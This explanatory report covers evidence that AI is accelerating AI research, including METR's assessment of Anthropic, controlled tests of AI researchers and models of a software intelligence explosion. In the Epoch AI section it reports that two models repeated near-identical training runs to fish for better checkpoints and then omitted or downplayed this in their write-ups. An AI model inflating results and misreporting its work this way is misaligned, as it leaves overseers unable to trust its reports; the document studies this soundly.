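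The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its index to April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline period starts, so the field as a whole was already progressing quickly during the baseline period. But Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so some of its later speed may have come from catching up.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the baseline period, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They based this on the index and other evidence, some of which is not public. Every version of the index estimate is above 1, so some acceleration is likely, but the range around "twice as fast" is very wide.

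### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up its models' improvement simply by increasing its training computation faster. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace of progress has exactly doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

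The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is less than half. Researchers use computation to test ideas as well as to train the finished model. If AI lets them come up with and code more ideas, the company has a strong reason to give them more computation for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

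labour^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If labour and computation both grew to four times what they would otherwise have been, algorithms would improve four times as fast. With the extra labour alone, they would improve only 2.1 times as fast.

METR's finding about training computation does not settle whether Anthropic expanded its experiments in this way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that it did not, and that only labour has grown faster. If Tadepalli is right, AI still has an important indirect role, because the extra computation became worth buying when AI made the researchers faster. But a government would then have a better chance of slowing progress by limiting computation for research.

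METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion is among the assessment's most important and hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

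### What Anthropic withheld

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

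The hidden evidence may not be much more conclusive than the published part. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

METR also disclosed that a member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computation between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also noted that it could lose future access to a company if it criticised that company's redactions.

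The timing was also sensitive, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company whose research is speeding up, and Anthropic decided which evidence investors could see. But the same finding suggested that Anthropic was at or past one of its own warning thresholds, which could discourage investors. There is no good reason to think that METR reached its conclusion to please Anthropic. It would still be useful for a second evaluator to see the same evidence, and for the study to be repeated at other companies, since this one covered only Anthropic.

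### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's plan for managing the risks of more capable models. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI automation is plausibly the cause, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

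In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering February to July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

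The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

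This is why METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but disagreed about whether they had crossed the threshold.

By early November, the documents for Anthropic's share sale said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's published assessment. (She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.) Her reading is reasonable, but the assessment does not quite establish it. METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, while the threshold refers to overall capabilities. The threshold also uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, and METR's baseline may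 include a slow period.

A threshold of 2 is of limited use when reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could honestly believe for many months that it was just below the threshold. The public learned only in November what Anthropic had considered plausible in August. The length of task that leading models can complete now doubles in little more than three months, so this delay counts against AI progress on the warning test.

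### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra estimates that speedup at about tenfold, in three steps.

She begins with effective compute. Because it is the product of training computation and algorithmic gains, the exponential growth rates of the two add. Suppose that algorithms used to supply a share s of the growth, and that training computation keeps growing as before. To double the total, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

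1 + 1/s

The factor is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two thirds of the earlier growth and 3 if they supplied half. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Next she considers what it takes to improve algorithms. She assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter about equally, and that they combine as economists often assume inputs do, in what they call a Cobb-Douglas function:

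rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computation for experiments)

If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for easy ideas running out sooner when progress is faster. The human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift just to maintain the new pace. Since Anthropic has kept up this pace for some months, Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. She says the true figure could plausibly be much higher or lower.

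A tenfold uplift is more than giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten rarely does ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares the uplift to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The squaring makes Cotra's result very sensitive to the starting point. If progress is 1.4 times as fast, METR's figure for all developers, the first two steps give an uplift of only about 3. The ends of METR's range, 1.1 and 2.9, give uplifts of about 1.3 and 23. The treatment of computation matters just as much. If Anthropic doubled its computation for experiments relative to the earlier trend, as Tadepalli's argument would allow, the required uplift would be half as large. Cotra is right that, if computation has not sped up too, researchers must have sped up by more than progress did, but the evidence for her figure of ten is weak.

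### What staff say, and what their code shows

Anthropic's employees report even larger gains. In a February 2026 internal survey, the median researcher said Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos, the average estimate was 4 times. By October, staff in informal emoji polls on Slack said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the poll results as very loose evidence.

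The surveys have many weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Todd adds that the people who use AI most were the most likely to respond.

People may also judge their speed on tasks quite accurately and still exaggerate how much more they achieve. METR (2026) asked technical workers about both. The median answer was that AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

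An earlier METR trial found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without them. But the tools dated from early 2025, and METR has struggled to repeat the experiment with better ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many more developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. Self-reports probably overestimate the benefit of AI tools, but the newer trial probably underestimates it, because the developers who gain most may be the ones staying away.

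In May 2026, staff were reporting that AI had made them 4 times as productive, but Todd preferred Greenblatt's estimate that the true figure was about 1.6. Because progress also needs computation, Todd calculated that this would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Cotra's first two steps, worked backwards from an uplift of 1.6, give nearly the same answer, between 1.1 and 1.2. The gap between Todd's modest estimate and Cotra's dramatic one therefore comes mostly from starting with different facts, six months apart, rather than from different views of how research works.

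A rough calculation brings the two estimates closer together. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in October as in the spring, their estimate of 12 corresponds to a true uplift of about 5. Working backwards again from 5 gives progress about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This is well within METR's range. Nobody has tested the assumption that a casual Slack poll and an earlier survey exaggerate equally, but the calculation shows that METR's result could be roughly right even if the staff are much too optimistic.

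Another way to estimate the uplift is to measure how much code people produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each merging eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the researchers behind METR's time horizons, worked out what this eightfold increase might mean. If coding was half of a researcher's job, AI does not help with the other half, and the two halves combine as in Cotra's formula, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa found that this result hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. When coding becomes faster, researchers shift their time towards whatever is most useful, and the amount of code they produce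 already reflects that choice.

The estimate is weakest in assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI tends to write longer programs, and people now ask for many small extras that they would not have written by hand. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold and the uplift is only about 1.6. Kwa allowed for such problems and still thought an uplift of about 2.5 most likely, though some colleagues at METR thought he was placing too much weight on a single measure. He has a good reply to the complaint about length, which is that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

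Anthropic has published more striking figures, including results from a test in which models make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It also notes that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. Making one piece of code run faster is only a small part of research.

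### Delegating tasks is not the same as faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI does not amount to faster progress. This matters because most of the evidence from inside companies is about delegation. If AI instantly did 80% of a researcher's work, the remaining 20% would still take as long as before, so the researcher would be at most five times as fast. The gain may be much smaller if researchers have to wait a week for available computers before each experiment. Running more experiments also doesn't speed up progress if researchers learn nothing from them.

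METR's result is a partial answer to this argument, because its index estimate measures how quickly the finished models improved, rather than how many tasks people delegated or how productive they felt. If that rate has roughly doubled, progress on well-specified tasks really is faster.

It is harder to show that delegation caused the acceleration. METR's estimate that 80% of it comes from AI is subjective and rests partly on hidden evidence. Davidson thinks the result at least rules out the strongest claim about bottlenecks, that extra labour hardly helps unless computation also grows faster. This depends on his assumption that only labour grew faster. He adds that anyone who doubts AI's role still has to explain the acceleration. If it did not come from more research effort, AI must have become easier to improve, as happened when developers began to use much more reinforcement learning.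 Neither explanation shows whether the acceleration will sustain itself, and Davidson thinks computation could still become a bottleneck later.

The result is also weak evidence about work that is hard to specify. Newsroom America reports that in November METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding which questions are worth asking is a large part of research, and a company can double its benchmark progress while people still do nearly all of that deciding.

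Narayanan's objection applies more strongly to the available figures from OpenAI. Its agents' 46% success rate on research tasks of a few hours measures how much work the company can delegate, not how quickly its models improve. METR's figure of 1.4 covers all developers' models, including Anthropic's, so it doesn't isolate OpenAI's. To find out whether OpenAI has sped up as much as Anthropic, an evaluator would need the scores of OpenAI's unreleased models and the dates its staff began using them.

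## Controlled tests of AI as a researcher

Inside an AI company, people and AI systems work on the same projects, so the company's data can't show which parts of the research AI could do alone. In a controlled test, researchers give AI a fixed task under stated limits and compare the result with what people achieved. These tests are much smaller than the work of a real laboratory, but outsiders can usually examine the evidence. By contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration. So far, AI has done very well in tests where each experiment quickly produces a score, but much worse when it has to invent a method or judge whether an idea is good.

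### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known early test is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), which randomly assigned whether experienced programmers could use AI on each task. The programmers took about 20% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust AI companies' surveys of their own staff.

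Later data in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) suggest instead that newer models speed programmers up, probably by more than the raw figures show. Some programmers refused to take part, and others joined but held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a misleading measure. Suppose three tasks take 40 minutes each by hand, or two hours in all. If three agents work side by side and each needs an hour, every task takes 50% longer, but the programmer finishes all three in half the time.

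METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids these problems. All participants used AI on the same task, and each was randomly assigned a model. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't compare either group with people working without AI. It also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of work that suits AI best.

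### Choosing experiments

AI researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the last two of these skills. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, on topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and kept the details secret so that no model could learn the answers in advance. The model being tested describes each experiment in words. So that its programming skill doesn't affect its score, a second AI, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU (the type of chip used to train AI) and reports the results.

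Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same AI programmer and the same limit of 40 GPU hours. The experts were paid to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The models faced a demanding standard, since they had to compete with the best human attempt on each task.

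The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs for the same result

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, equivalent to reaching the expert's final score in about 17 hours instead of 40. This figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly between tasks. A run cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

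But final results are improving much more slowly than efficiency. The models' scores at the end of their 40 hours, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two measures can diverge because later experiments usually add less than earlier ones. If, for example, the score grew with the fifth root of GPU time, doubling it would take 32 times as much GPU time. If models' efficiency doubled every three months, their final scores would then take 15 months to double. Better choice of experiments saves a lot of time in reaching a known standard, but it may do much less to push results beyond it.

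The main weakness of TasteVal is that its tasks are unusually easy to check. Scoring typically takes under ten minutes, and the scores a model receives while working are a good guide to its final score. To measure the effect of this feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scores from four tasks and had the models devise their own measures of success. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, since the experts had the scores. Still, it suggests that losing quick feedback roughly halves a model's efficiency, which is equivalent to losing about three months of progress at the recent pace.

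The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

### Inventing a method

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 AI solutions for anything new. None contained a component that was missing from the published literature. The better ones mostly combined known techniques. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% altered a known technique. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for invention, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better than AI at inventing.

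*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to devise a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced the technique.

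Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain over a strong existing method. This figure accounts for Sol's technique making training much slower; without that adjustment, it is 35%. Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Both models noted this problem in their transcripts but went ahead anyway. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. If people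 have to check every result this carefully, they lose much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Epoch's comparison is hard on the models in one respect, because the human technique was a published success and many other ideas people tried in the same period must have failed. A typical human attempt with 3,000 GPU hours might not have reached 15% either. One task is also weak evidence about invention in general. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result in its own test of research agents. Newer models differed widely in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none found a fundamentally new method.

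Epoch also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out during the study. The paper was probably in both models' training data, so these runs didn't test whether they could invent the technique themselves. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the human technique, but it still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper's text. The models therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with new ones.

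### Answering an open question

Agents can also take on a whole research project, without a fixed score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that delegating tasks is not the same as faster progress, is on the team. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model designed for tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each paper's research question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and separate credits for GPUs. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

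Both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' engineering was much better. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but they did none of the research. The quality of the engineering surprised the team, because before the test, 9 of the 11 members who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

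The agents went wrong mainly in deciding what to do with their results. They began with hypotheses much like the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Another copy of the AI reviewed their work more than a dozen times. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again.

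Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to inflate their results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents had a number to beat, while these agents had to write a paper that would survive expert criticism.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading. They had also spent months on the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Still, these weaknesses probably don't explain grades this low. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the failures recurred.

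### Judging ideas

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that depend directly on judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed tests of AI that METR's staff did not find useful, though Newsroom America reports that the designs have improved. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

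Such ratings are hard to turn into a trend. METR's own staff judge what counts as a useful evaluation, and experts can reasonably disagree about how good a philosophical argument is. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain difficult to establish.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. According to a forum discussion of the paper, the human judges agreed more often than chance only after they had talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. The models had no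 such opportunity, so some of the gap between Fable 5 and the human expert may reflect the benefits of discussion.

### What slow feedback does

These studies used different models, but newer AI can't fully explain the better results, because Opus 4.8 took part in both TasteVal and the test by Kirgis and colleagues. In TasteVal its multiplier was 0.84, close to that of the best human experts, but it also wrote both of the papers rejected in the other test. The kind of work must therefore account for much of the difference. When a score comes back within minutes, a model can drop a poor experiment and try another. If it abandons a good hypothesis too early, the mistake may go unnoticed until an expert reads the finished paper, when no time is left to correct it.

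This fits the division of labour that the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* described in November 2026. AI agents write code and run experiments, and sometimes propose and test their own ideas, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

How long people will keep the remaining work depends on whether AI's weakness at it is temporary or lasting. TasteVal offers weak evidence that it is temporary. Without the scores, the older and newer models lost a similar share of their efficiency, so the newer one was still far ahead. If that pattern holds more widely, AI could become good at research with slow feedback soon after it masters research with quick feedback. But TasteVal's tasks still had a definite goal and experiments that took hours, whereas it can take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

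A repeat of Epoch's test with newer models would be the most informative next result, if it covered several human inventions the models had never seen. Higher scores on TasteVal would mostly confirm what is already known, and a better grade for an AI-written paper would depend heavily on who reviewed it. Epoch's test has a measurable standard, and developers could immediately use a technique that passed it to train the next model. If the new models again reached only 15%, people would probably remain the main source of new methods for a while. If they matched several of the inventions with honest write-ups, AI could supply ideas as well as test them, and much more of the research loop could run without people.

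## Theoretical models: when the pace would change sharply

If AI took over all AI research, progress could keep accelerating, settle at a faster but steady pace, or speed up for a while and then fade. No AI has yet done this research by itself, so nobody can test which would happen. Economists and AI researchers have instead modeled the process mathematically, and they mostly agree on what would make progress keep accelerating, but the data are too poor to show whether those conditions hold.

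### A loop on fixed chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss a feedback loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If a company has handed all its research to AI and can't get any more chips, doubling the useful work its AI does per chip also doubles its research labour. The extra labour finds better algorithms, which raise the work done per chip again. Eth and Davidson call progress that keeps speeding up in this way on unchanged hardware a "software intelligence explosion".

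Researchers find the easy ideas first, though, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Davidson captures both forces in one number, r. In his definition, given in *the ai explosion might never happen*, r is the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles.

For quality to double once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI doing the research is now twice as productive, which halves the time it needs. So

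time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The next three then depend entirely on r:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 31 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 180 months |

If r is exactly 1, AI's rising productivity offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress stays exponential. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

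If r is 2, the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into the first 41 months. Quality can't become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson expects the returns to research to get worse at some point. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes another limit, the time each trip round the loop takes. If a new model takes at least three months to train, and each new model brings one doubling, the doublings speed up until the fifth and then keep coming every three months. Quality would still grow sixteenfold a year, but exponentially rather than explosively.

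An explosion of this kind does not require a sudden jump. Progress would become too fast to count as gentle long before it stopped being smooth, and it might look quite ordinary in the early stages. If r were 1.07, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last.

Researchers estimate r by comparing two growth rates. When research effort grows exponentially, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so if effort doubles once a year and software quality doubles twice a year, r is 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. The central figures are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. In the example above, four doublings would take 60 months at the lowest of these values and 31 months at the highest.

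Most of the ranges around these estimates include values on both sides of 1. Unsurprisingly, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill report in *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experts disagree wildly about whether an explosion would happen. The estimates may also be too low, because they count only reductions in the computation needed for the same performance. Forethought argues that new abilities, which are much harder to count, may have mattered even more. ChatGPT, for example, was far more useful than the model it was built on but didn't need much less computation to run.

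### Experiments need chips too

The simple loop assumes that research needs only labour, but AI researchers also need computation to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI supplies ten times as much labour but the number of chips stays the same, much of that labour may be idle while experiments run.

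How much this matters depends on how well labour can stand in for computation. A clever researcher can sometimes replace ten experiments with one, or work out on paper that an idea will fail. If labour is a poor substitute, such tricks soon run out. One simple version is

research effort = 2 / (1/labour + 1/computation)

with both inputs starting at 1. Ten times the labour then gives 1.8 times the effort, and a hundred times the labour gives just under 2. No amount of labour can take it past 2. If effort were instead the square root of labour times computation, as in Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour would give 3.2 times the effort, a hundred times would give 10, and there would be no ceiling.

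Even without a ceiling, fixed computation makes an explosion harder to reach. In Greenblatt's formula, labour has an exponent of 0.55, so doubling labour multiplies effort by only 1.46. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds about 1.8. Of the four central estimates of r, only the one for language models is above this threshold, and only slightly. If labour substitutes poorly for computation, the acceleration eventually stops whatever the value of r, because extra labour adds less and less.

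However, better software can also let a company run more experiments with the same amount of computation. Forethought points out that past algorithmic improvements have reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs. If each doubling of software quality also let a company run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, the threshold for r would fall back to 1.

It is unclear whether small experiments are useful enough. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old AI designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, and all but about 2.6-fold of that came from changes that help more at larger scale. Companies with fixed computation might therefore quickly exhaust the ideas that work at their scale. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements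 because computation was growing, which made those the ones worth looking for. If so, researchers might find other improvements once computation stopped growing.

Attempts to measure how easily labour can replace computation have been inconclusive. A company could settle much of the question by randomly giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra computation, and Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind. It would be expensive, but we would learn more from it than from another decade of data on chess programs.

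### Which links have become stronger

METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is the best recent evidence on the loop. Davidson thinks it shows fairly clearly that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but he considers it weaker evidence that an explosion would follow. To explain why, he divides the loop into three stages.

More capable AI has to supply more research labour, and Davidson changed his view of this link the most. He now thinks it is much stronger than he did before, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index went with a large rise in labour.

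The extra labour then has to raise total research effort, and a shortage of computation could still limit how much it does so. Davidson changed his mind only slightly, because he had always thought that such a shortage was most likely to appear later. The formula for poor substitutes shows how that could happen. The first doubling of labour raises effort by a third, but going from 8 to 16 times the original labour raises it by only 6%. A company in the early part of this curve could therefore honestly report that it saw no bottleneck.

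Finally, the research effort has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than he used to, because part of the recent speed-up seems to have come from progress getting easier.

The strengths of the three stages multiply, so one weak stage can cancel two strong ones. If a 10% rise in capability brings 30% more labour, but that labour raises total effort by only 3%, the loop is weaker than if the same rise brought 10% more labour and raised total effort by 10%. Most of the new evidence is about the supply of labour, but the main doubt is about how much that labour achieves.

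### More tasks, or more work on each task

The number r also does not distinguish between having many AI researchers and having good ones. If research labour is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computation.

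An explosion needs both AI that can do nearly every research task and enough chips to run it at large scale. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and becomes almost free to run. Under Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. Now suppose AI can do nearly every task, but the company's chips can run only enough AI to match its human staff. Research output can then at most double. Learning to do more tasks would not help, since the company would have to divide the same amount of AI labour among them.

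Tadepalli calculates r separately for efficiency and capability, and both values must exceed 1. For efficiency, he estimates that the computation needed for the same performance falls about 2.5-fold each year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the work that still requires people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software rather than more computation, counts only that share, and gets an r of 3.45.

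Because these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of them, so progress accelerated without any extra chips or people. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. It does show that the evidence is finely balanced. In his central case, a 6% cut in the return to efficiency would prevent an explosion.

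In the simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Estimates of that rate in his sources range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Knowing how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none of the uncertainty, so in this model the well-known chart of that growth is of little use for judging whether an explosion is likely.

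Time horizons may deserve more weight than that, because Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. In controlled tests, AI failed more because it lacked quick feedback than because tasks were long. If that weakness lasts, AI could automate research much more slowly than its horizon suggests, and capability would be the tighter limit. Tadepalli also leaves out computation for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it is. His model does not represent AI with better research judgment than any person well, and such AI could make an explosion easier.

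### Narrow and broad acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for a self-sustaining loop using a quantity companies can measure, the rise in research effort with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so r is 1. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

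Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made the company's researchers four times as productive between the two releases, as they reported, each point would have raised their productivity by about 9%. The real figure is probably lower, since staff tend to exaggerate and labour is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop was getting stronger but could not yet sustain itself.

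But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The paper came out in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

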